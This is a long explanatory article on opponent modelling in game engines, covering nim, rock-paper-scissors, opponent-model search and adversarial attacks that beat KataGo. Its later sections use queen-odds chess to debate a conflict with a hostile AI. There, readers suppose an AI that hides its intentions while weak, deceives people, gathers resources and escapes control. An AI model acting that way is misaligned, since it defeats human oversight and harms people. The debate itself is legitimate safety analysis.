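This proof holds however the opponent chooses moves, whether the opponent is a beginner, a world champion or someone who has read the engine's code. A mistake by the opponent raises the position's value for the engine, and the engine keeps the gain without having predicted the mistake. Standard engines routinely beat weaker players this way.

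The game *nim-5*, an example in Donkers's (2003) doctoral thesis on opponent models, *Nosce Hostem*, shows what the guarantee leaves out. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can force a win by taking one match. The second player must then leave between one and three of the remaining four, and the first player takes them all.

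Now suppose the second player knows that the first player never takes three. With four matches left, the second player takes one. The first player needs to take three to win, but takes one or two and loses. Minimax gives the second player no reason to choose this reply, since all three replies lose against best play. With the model, the second player can see that only taking one works. If the model is wrong, the second player is no worse off, because the position was already lost.

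### Rock-paper-scissors

Modelling the opponent is riskier when there is something to lose. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose simultaneously, and anyone who always makes the same choice will lose to an opponent who notices. Bowling and Veloso (2004) use the game in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* to explain why players sometimes need to randomise. The game's only equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to play each option a third of the time.

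Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the average results are

rock: *s* − *p*

paper: *r* − *s*

scissors: *p* − *r*.

These add up to zero, so a player who chooses each option a third of the time will average exactly zero against anyone.

Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then gains 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round, or 25 points in 100 rounds. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses a point every round, and the whole gain is gone after 25 rounds. If *q* is the probability that the opponent has already switched, paper is better than the random mix only when

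0.25(1 − *q*) − *q* > 0, so *q* < 0.2.

The opponent could also be playing rock too often on purpose, as bait. They would lose 25 points over 100 rounds, then switch to scissors, and come out ahead if the other player took more than 25 rounds to notice.

Playing paper in one round out of ten and the random mix in the rest would reduce both the gain and the possible loss to a tenth. The break-even probability would still be 20%, because their ratio would not change.

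Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied what they called safe opponent exploitation, which means exploiting an opponent's mistakes without giving up the guarantee. This is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, because the random mix wins nothing on average, so the player has no winnings to risk. In many other games, some mistakes lose points even against a player who follows the safe strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm call these mistakes gifts. A player can risk the points gained from gifts and still be sure of at least the value of the game overall.

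The same idea applies within a single game of chess. Suppose the starting position is a draw with best play, and the opponent blunders into a lost position. The engine can then set a trap that leads to a draw if the opponent sees through it. This is safe in Ganzfried and Sandholm's sense, because the engine still gets at least the draw it began with, but it would be a poor decision if a simple winning move were available.

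At large odds, the engine has no guaranteed result better than a loss to protect. If it starts without its queen, it is already lost against perfect play, so no gamble can lead to a worse result, though the wrong gamble can still miss a better practical chance. The argument for ignoring the opponent is therefore much stronger in even games than in the handicap games where engines most need a model.

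### How accurate must the model be?

Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, calculated when an engine should use speculative play, his term for playing an inferior move in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. He dropped the assumption, made in Claude Shannon's 1950 plan for a chess program, that the opponent evaluates and searches in the same way as the program.

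In his simplest model, the engine knows the exact value of every position and chooses between the best move and one that costs it *a* points. The opponent makes a mistake half the time, and each mistake gives the engine *b* points. The engine predicts the reply to each of its moves, and each prediction is wrong with probability ε. Speculation is worth considering only when the engine predicts a correct reply to its best move and a mistake after the inferior one. In that case, the best move gains ε*b* on average and the inferior one gains (1 − ε)*b* − *a*, so the inferior move is better when

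*b* / *a* > 1 / (1 − 2ε).

If an engine's predictions are always right, an inferior move is worth playing when the opponent's mistake is larger than the engine's own. If the predictions are right 75% of the time, the opponent's mistake must be twice as large, and at 60% it must be five times as large. If the predictions are no better than a coin toss, the inferior move is never worth playing.

Jansen tested speculative play in the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always win, but winning is difficult and the fifty-move rule limits how many moves it can take. Computers had solved this endgame, so a program could look up the best move for any position in a database. In 1977 Ken Thompson's program Belle used such a database to defend with the rook against the American grandmaster Walter Browne. Each game began from a position in which the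 queen's side could win the rook in 31 moves. Browne failed to win the first game and captured the rook in the second on move 50, just in time.

Jansen wanted to make a program even harder to beat by having it predict human mistakes from common rules of thumb. In 24 games by masters and grandmasters, he found that players made a mistake about once every three moves and that each mistake delayed the win by 2.24 moves on average. He estimated that his predictions of human moves were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. For an opponent who errs on a third of the moves, his full formula requires *b*/*a* to be at least 1.5 if 15% of the predictions are wrong, and at least 5.6 if 40% are. To gain the average delay of 2.24 moves, the program could therefore give up at most about 1.5 moves at the lower error rate and 0.4 at the higher one.

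Jansen's first program could give up as many as three moves and did no better than one that chose at random among the best moves. A later version caused human players to make larger errors on average than a standard database program did. According to his analysis, speculation works best against opponents of intermediate strength, because the strongest players make too few mistakes and weak players make so many that the program doesn't need to take risks.

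The formula also implies that a model should always help when several moves are equally good, as long as its predictions are better than chance. In that case *a* is zero, so the engine loses nothing by choosing the move most likely to cause a mistake. Examples are the losing position in nim-5 and a queen-odds game in which every move loses against best play.

Later experiments by Donkers suggest that even this use of a model is not always reliable. Using the two positions from Browne's games, he had a chess program defend with the rook against a copy that lacked the database. The defender was given its opponent's exact evaluation function and chose only among the best database moves. From the first position, the model raised the average length of the game from 37.4 moves to as many as 42.2, depending on how far ahead the defender speculated. From the second, it often shortened the average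 game, from 40.3 moves to 36.4 in the worst case. Each average comes from only 20 games, but several of the differences in both directions were statistically significant.

### Predicting the reply from the opponent's own evaluation

In 1993, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch in Haifa and Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues in Maastricht independently invented a more general method, opponent-model search. An engine using this method has two evaluation functions, its own and a copy of the opponent's. On the opponent's turns, it uses the copy to predict the opponent's reply, then uses its own function to judge how good that reply is for itself.

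Suppose one move is worth 7 to the engine whatever happens. Another move allows two replies:

| Reply | Engine's evaluation | Opponent's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 |

Both evaluations score positions from the engine's side, so the opponent aims for a low score. Minimax assumes that the opponent will answer the second move with B, which makes that move worth 6, so it plays the first move, which is worth 7. Opponent-model search predicts A, because the opponent rates it lower, and plays the second move for an expected 8. If the prediction is wrong, the engine gets 6 instead of 7. The possible gain and the risk are both one point, so the prediction has to be right more than half the time for the second move to be better on average. Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1994) defined these two quantities and proposed versions of the search that weigh them against each other.

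Carmel and Markovitch (1994), in *The M\* Algorithm*, gave the simulated opponent its own model of the engine, which could in turn contain a model of the opponent, and so on. They showed that an accurate model improved the program's play, while an inaccurate one could make it worse. Their program could also learn an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from past moves. It needed only a few examples if the opponent's strategy was fixed and the program already knew which features of a position the opponent might consider.

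They also designed a version for uncertain models, which assumes only that the opponent's evaluation lies within some margin of the predicted one. With a margin of zero, the engine treats the prediction as exact. As the margin grows, the engine has to prepare for the worst of a larger set of possible replies, until the method becomes minimax. This fits the description of minimax in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) as a method for a player who knows nothing about how the opponent makes decisions.

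### When a perfect model makes play worse

Donkers found that opponent-model search could turn a winning engine into a losing one even when the engine had an exact copy of the opponent's evaluation. His test used Lines of Action, a game in which each player tries to connect all their pieces into one group. The engine evaluated positions with a neural network, and its opponent used a simple rule that favoured pieces near the centre. Each score below comes from 60 games.

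| Moves searched ahead, counting both sides | Engine's score with minimax | Engine's score with an exact opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 29 |
| 3 | 42 | 24 |
| 4 | 39 | 14 |
| 5 | 42 | 14 |

Donkers traces the collapse mainly to mistakes in the engine's own evaluation. In an invented example of such a mistake, the engine can play a safe move worth 6 or a second move that allows two replies. One reply leads to a position worth 5. The other leads to a position worth 2, which the engine overrates at 9.

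A minimax engine assumes that the opponent will avoid the position that the engine wrongly scores at 9. It therefore scores the second move at 5 and plays the safe one, so the error does no harm. An engine with an accurate opponent model correctly predicts that the opponent will choose that position, which is actually worth 2. But it also scores the position at 9, so it treats this good reply as a blunder. It plays the second move for an expected 9 and gets only 2.

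Donkers calls the overrated position an attractor. The more the engine overrates such a position, the more it favors moves that lead there, and an opponent who judges the position correctly will gladly cooperate. Minimax limits the damage because it values a move by the reply that looks worst for the engine, so one overrated position seldom raises the move's value. Attractors may also explain why the model did more harm when the engine searched further ahead, since a larger tree contains more positions that the engine might badly overrate.

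To avoid attractors, the engine should overrate a position only if the opponent overrates it too. That is hard to ensure when neither evaluation is perfect. Lc0's odds networks are partly protected because they learn their values from games against an imitation human. If a network keeps steering into a position it overrates, it will lose those games and its value for that position will fall. This helps only against opponents who play like the imitation.

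One remedy is to allow for uncertainty about the opponent. In *Probabilistic Opponent-Model Search*, Donkers, Uiterwijk and van den Herik replaced the single predicted opponent with a weighted mix of several types, one of which can evaluate positions just as the engine does. In his thesis, Donkers tested this in bao, a board game from Zanzibar in which players sow stones around rows of holes. The mix did better than a single predicted opponent in every comparison, and it beat minimax by a small but statistically significant margin in four of 16 pairings.

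In those four cases, the engine gave a weight of 70% to 90% to the possibility that its opponent evaluated positions as it did. It played worse with the lower weights that best predicted the opponent's moves. An engine may therefore do better if it slightly overestimates its opponent, because this helps protect it from its own errors. The gains would probably have been smaller under a time limit, because the engine with the model needed much more computing time than its opponent to search to the same depth. Donkers concluded that opponent-model search was less useful in practice than researchers had expected.

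### How later searches cope with a poor model

How much a bad model hurts also depends on the kind of search. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, varied the accuracy of the opponent model in a simple real-time strategy game. They compared Monte Carlo tree search, the family that includes AlphaZero's search, with a method that evolves whole sequences of actions. The evolutionary method was much more sensitive to the model's accuracy.

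In *Know your Enemy*, Weil, Czech and colleagues (2023) used tree search in Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up with bombs. In one version of the search, every opponent followed a fixed model. The second version explored the nearest opponent's moves with the agent's own neural network and used the fixed model for the other opponents. When the network was untrained, the second version did far worse. The agent became overconfident because it planned to exploit mistakes that real opponents did not make. After the network had learned from a million example positions, the second version did better at 250 or more simulations per move.

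Weil and colleagues also warn that searching deeper can make play worse if the model differs from the real opponents. A longer search tailors the agent's moves more closely to the model, including where the model is wrong. Search-contempt carries the same risk, although in Joshi's tests the odds engine kept improving with more calculation. Weil and colleagues' agent played Pommerman, which has four players, so no minimax strategy could have guaranteed it a result.

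### Models that never reach the truth

An engine could start with a rough model of its opponent and correct it as it plays. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) sets a modest standard for this. If the opponent never changes strategy, the model should approach that strategy as the number of games grows. The paper calls a method that meets this standard "consistent" and proves that one widely used method fails to meet it.

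That method starts with a few candidate strategies and updates the probability of each one after every game. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 80% of the time, but no candidate does so more than 50% of the time. The model is a weighted average of the candidates, so its estimate for rock can never exceed 50%. The error is harmless here because paper is the best answer either way.

Ganzfried's other example is more worrying. The opponent plays each option a third of the time, and the candidates, in the order rock, paper, scissors, are

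(0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

The average of these three is exactly the opponent's strategy, so the method could represent it. But over many rounds, the probability of each candidate depends on the product of its three numbers, which are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. If the candidates start out equally likely and the opponent plays each option 100 times, the probability of the first candidate will be

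1 / (1 + (0.018/0.032)^100 + (0.030/0.032)^100) ≈ 99.8%.

The best response to that candidate is scissors, with an expected gain of 0.2 points a round. Against the real opponent, scissors gains nothing, and an opponent who notices that the player chooses it every round can switch to rock and win every time.

Ganzfried's own algorithm estimates the opponent's strategy directly instead of choosing among candidates, and its estimate approaches the true strategy if the games reveal enough about it. It is meant for games with hidden information, such as poker, where a player often never sees the cards behind an opponent's decision. When nothing is hidden, counting the opponent's choices in each position is enough in theory. In chess and Go this could work for openings, but most later positions never occur twice, so there would be no earlier choices to count. *CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette,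 2025) says that the methods of Jansen and Donkers need detailed knowledge of the particular game to produce a model.

A model that has matched an opponent's play so far doesn't protect against an opponent who adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays paper because the opponent always plays rock has an accurate model only until the opponent switches.

### The attacks on KataGo

The minimax guarantee depends on the engine knowing the exact value of every position. Real engines estimate these values, and a large enough error lets even a poor player win. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 by training a program, known as an adversarial policy, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

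The attacker had a nearly ideal opponent model. In its tree search, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. KataGo's network stayed fixed even after losses, so the model never went out of date. KataGo searched as usual, as if its opponent would play the way it did.

The first attackers won by getting KataGo to pass and so end the game while a few of their stones were still scattered across its territory. A human referee would have ignored those stones, but under the strict computer scoring rules KataGo lost most of its points because of them. This worked in more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search.

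A later attack won by capturing stones. The attacker let KataGo surround a small group, then surrounded the ring of stones that KataGo had formed around it. KataGo rated the ring as safe until the stones could no longer be saved. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings far above human strength. More calculation helped KataGo only partly, and the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million playouts a move. But the attacker otherwise played so badly that it lost to human amateurs. People could also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

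KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training a new attacker against each defended engine.

| Defence | Wins by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

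The defences helped against older attacks, but none stopped an attacker that had trained against the defended version. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. These results do not settle how vulnerable a 2026 network is, because KataGo has continued to train. Showing that the flaw is gone would require the current network to beat a new attacker trained against it, not just the old ones.

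The attacks are strong evidence that an accurate opponent model can be worth more than skill at the game. But the attacker had much better conditions than any engine has against a person. It could consult its opponent's network at every step, play as many training games as it needed and count on its opponent never adapting. Shin Jin-seo had none of these advantages in July 2026, and he won without such an attack.

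KataGo's losses are much weaker evidence that it should have modelled its opponent. Its main error was to misjudge the board by rating a doomed ring of stones as safe. With accurate values, it would have saved the ring against any opponent. A model of ordinary human players might even have made things worse by giving the attacker's moves a very low probability, since hardly anyone played this way before the attack became known.

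A model of the attacker could have helped a little. KataGo's search gives few playouts to moves that its own network considers unlikely, so with better predictions it would have spent more playouts on the line that ends in the capture. To measure this effect, researchers could let KataGo predict the attacker's moves with the attacker's network but keep evaluating positions with its own. If it still lost most of its games, nearly all of the problem would be in how it evaluates positions.

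## What has been argued from these games about AI more capable than people?

The attacks on KataGo let a weak player win by exploiting a flaw. Another way to beat a stronger player is to start with more pieces. In a 2023 essay, titotal described games against Stockfish with this kind of handicap and used them to argue about a conflict between people and a hostile AI.

The essay answers Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a far more intelligent AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss how such a fight would go, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal's reply has five steps:

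1. If greater intelligence always won, Stockfish would have beaten titotal even without its queen.
2. In fact, titotal won about nine games in ten.
3. A large enough advantage in resources can therefore beat greater intelligence.
4. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be much more intelligent than they are, but they would have far more resources.
5. The AI's intelligence alone therefore does not settle who would win.

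titotal adds that a less intelligent AI that people can control might help them defeat a more intelligent one that they can't.

titotal doesn't claim that people would win, and accepts that we can learn almost nothing from the games about how large an advantage they would need. At queen odds, titotal had 30% more material than Stockfish, but writes that having 30% more people would not be nearly enough, since generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered.

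Step 3 hardly needs an experiment. An engine with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however well it plays. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent. Titotal's games added an estimate of how large an advantage is enough in chess, and critics attacked that estimate.

### Was Stockfish the right opponent?

Several readers replied that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test, because it did not take into account that its opponent was a weak human. One compared Stockfish to a hostile AI that never sends a laboratory the instructions for making a weapon, because it assumes the staff are as intelligent as it is and would realise what they were making.

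Strong human players do much better than Stockfish did when they give up a queen. Readers of titotal's essay mentioned two grandmasters who gave up their queens early in every game on a chess website. Hikaru Nakamura still reached a rating of 2500 there, and Aman Hambleton reached 2100 by complicating positions, refusing exchanges and relying on opponents to run short of time. Their handicap was somewhat smaller than Stockfish's, since Hambleton got a pawn for the queen and usually drew the enemy king out of safety. But both would lose an even match to Stockfish, so their success must have come from knowing how people go wrong. The essay also mentions that a grandmaster might do better than an engine at odds by choosing traps for a particular opponent.

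titotal, on the other hand, did adapt to the handicap. One reader had put titotal's chances at queen odds at 1% and felt cheated on learning that titotal had exchanged pieces at every opportunity. The reader had imagined someone playing normal chess at a rating of 1100, and had forgotten that a person can change strategy when the game changes. The experiment therefore compared a weak player who adjusted to the extra queen with a strong one that did not adjust to the missing one.

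As a remedy, one of the critics in the same discussion proposed training a network on online games to predict a person's next move from their rating and the time limit. An engine would then use those predictions to choose its moves. The critic expected such an engine to be far better at giving odds than any engine then available. The Lc0 volunteers later built something similar by training networks against models that imitate human players, so this is one of the few claims in the debate that anyone has tested.

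In December 2024 Leela Chess Zero put the queen-odds bot's performance at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. Even at the bottom of that range, the Elo formula gives a player rated 1100 an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2000 − 1100)/400)) ≈ 0.6%,

compared with the 90% that titotal scored against Stockfish. A reader who later reviewed the essay concluded that LeelaQueenOdds had "severely undermined" its main empirical result, and voted against including it in a selection of the best posts of 2023. Another reviewer agreed that the essay was wrong but valued the discussion, because it had correctly predicted that an engine like this was possible.

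The two engines also show that an engine can be better at ordinary chess but worse at beating people when it starts without its queen. According to one commenter's rough ranking, Stockfish beats LeelaQueenOdds in an even game, LeelaQueenOdds without its queen beats strong humans, and strong humans beat Stockfish without its queen. Step 2 of titotal's argument treats Stockfish's failure as a limit on what intelligence can do with that handicap, but the failure showed only a limit of Stockfish.

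### How large a handicap is enough?

titotal's general conclusion survives this objection, because the odds engines have only raised the handicap that a person needs. For slow games, Leela Chess Zero estimated in December 2025 that a match would be fair at rook odds for a human rated about 2400 and at knight odds for one rated about 2600.

Many chess enthusiasts could not beat Lc0 with just an extra queen, especially at fast time limits, so the Lc0 team extended its list of handicaps as far as a queen and both rooks. If the queen-odds bot plays at 2000, then by the team's rule of 70 Elo per point of material, a player rated 1100 would need about 900 / 70 ≈ 13 more points for an even match, or 22 in total. An engine's pieces are worth about 31 points without the pawns, so it would start with only about two rooks' worth of pieces besides its king and pawns.

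That figure is probably too high, because it applies the rule far outside the range of games it came from. One person who had played only about 15 normal games of chess lost repeatedly at queen odds, then tried the bot without its bishops and knights, a handicap of 13 points, and needed about nine games to win one. The player reasoned that a powerful search is much less useful when there is little to search. Once the bot was down to a rook or so, it had few enough possible moves that a near-beginner could check each one for danger.

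People have been poor at guessing where the threshold lies. titotal cites a grandmaster who won 80% of games against the engine Komodo at knight odds, probably the 5–1 win by Smerdon that the *‘AI chess’ directory* lists under 2020. In March 2025 Larry Kaufman recalled that a decade earlier the best engine had been about even with typical grandmasters in blitz at knight odds. He wrote that suggesting queen odds back then would have seemed like a joke, but the bots were now getting close to that. He thought there had to be a limit, though the bots kept passing the limits people expected.

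In a later discussion, one participant used queen odds to argue for safety research. They compared safeguards, such as tools for examining an AI's internal computations, to extra pieces that would let people reliably beat a more intelligent system. They also guessed that people could reliably beat any engine at queen odds, even one trained with trillions of dollars. When they heard about LeelaQueenOdds, they answered that top players could still beat it, and that a queen and a knight would surely be enough against a god. Another participant replied that everyone agrees some handicap is enough, but that this isn't very useful when it is so hard to judge how much.

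Guesses about Go have been closer so far. One of titotal's critics believed KataGo, running on a home computer, could give the world's best players three or four stones. 강 reports that Shin Jin-seo won 2–1, which fits Wu's lower estimate of two stones, but the result doesn't show how many stones Shin would need against an engine trained to beat people.

### Chess and a real conflict

Even an accurate threshold for chess would be hard to apply to a conflict with an AI. In chess the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and neither can invent a new piece or persuade the other to resign. titotal accepts that secret information, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies would all favour the more intelligent side. Chess may therefore overstate the weaker side's chances in such a conflict.

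Readers of titotal's essay added further differences that would favour the AI. One disputed step 4, in which people discover the AI early, arguing that detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence and that a capable AI would have no reason to reveal itself while it was weak. In chess, by contrast, both sides are on the board and the handicap is agreed before play starts.

The same objection applies to how resources are counted. A person with an extra queen controls every piece, but humanity does not act as a single player. An AI could make alliances, deceive some people into working against others, and gather resources before any open conflict. Another reader pointed out that an AI trained on most of the world's written information would have an advantage in knowledge as well as intelligence. Speed would also matter more outside chess, because an AI could act many times before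 people responded, while a chess engine has to wait for its opponent to move.

Chess may also be harder for the weaker side than a real conflict with an AI would be. An AI might face a disadvantage much larger than starting without a queen if people discovered it while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. titotal writes that it would be hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". Another participant argued that in an unpredictable world, intelligence helps on average but may not decide a single contest. Even a far better meteorologist would struggle to predict the weather on a particular day next year, because the necessary measurements don't exist. An AI would face the same problem with facts it could not observe, such as the positions of submarines.

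These arguments support opposite conclusions, and none includes a measurement of how much its factor matters. A missile would work well against an AI confined to one known building, but not against one that nobody has noticed. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the situation in which a conflict would begin. Chess cannot settle this, because the players choose the starting position themselves.

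A critic of the essay made a prediction that is easier to test, that a starting advantage would help weak players less in Go than in chess because Go's larger board and longer games give the stronger player more chances to recover gradually. If so, the advantage of intelligence might grow further in larger and more open contests. The critic suggested playing engines against each other and measuring how much extra calculation makes up for a missing piece. The ten-game KataGo test from 2020 gives a rough figure for handicap stones in Go, but the comparison needs a similar test in chess.

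### Winning despite blind spots

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses the same engine to argue for greater concern about AI. Its main example is a fortress, a position in which the side with fewer pieces can always avoid losing. White has extra rooks, but Black can ignore them and move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A beginner can see that this is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until the fifty-move limit is close enough for its search to find the draw, and Lc0 does no better.

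Yet Stockfish's rating of about 3700 is more than 800 points above the highest human rating ever. The essay concludes that an AI could likewise win a fight for control of the future while failing at some tasks people find easy. A list of things an AI cannot do is therefore weak evidence that people could defeat it.

One reader commenting on the essay explained why the developers had not fixed the problem. Every change to Stockfish has to pass tests in which the engine plays itself. Fortresses are rare in those games, so recognising them had not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The reader thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker version that handled them correctly.

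An engine's blind spot matters more if its opponent can reach it. In an even game against Stockfish, a person will nearly always have a losing position long before a fortress appears. Reaching a fortress is easier with an extra rook, and Pablo Restrepo drew with the rook-odds bot by locking the pawns together. KataGo's attackers could steer towards its blind spot even without a handicap. So the essay is right that an engine can have obvious weaknesses and still dominate, but it is less certain to dominate an opponent who knows where those weaknesses are.

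### Testing against the wrong opponent

The strongest lesson from titotal's experiment is that Stockfish's results at queen odds were only a lower bound on what an engine could do there, because nobody had designed or trained Stockfish to beat a weaker player from a lost position. One critic made the same point about correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. If people can still compete with a standard engine at that pace, this shows little about how well an engine built for correspondence games would play.

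Chess provides good evidence for this. The odds engines are no stronger than Stockfish at ordinary chess, so their better results when giving odds cannot come from greater general ability. Search-contempt, for example, greatly improved Lc0's score at queen odds by changing only how the search chose the opponent's replies.

But a lower bound does not show how much better a system could do. The volunteers needed a good imitation of human play to train against, and chess websites supply millions of human games to imitate. Adapting a system to its opponents could be much harder where no such record exists. Someone who graphed the piece-odds bot's results on Lichess expected further work, such as modeling each player's usual mistakes, to improve the bot moderately but not hugely.

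The same writer considered what the bot's results mean for AI control, a field that tries to get useful work from a possibly hostile AI while preventing it from doing harm. An AI under such restrictions resembles an engine giving odds. The writer doubts that control will work, but already agreed with its supporters about how likely a roughly human-level AI would be to escape. They disagreed mainly about whether such an AI could make more powerful systems safe, and results at queen odds provide no evidence about that. The writer thought the games were more useful for people who assume that a large material advantage must beat greater skill, since they can test that assumption by playing with an extra queen.
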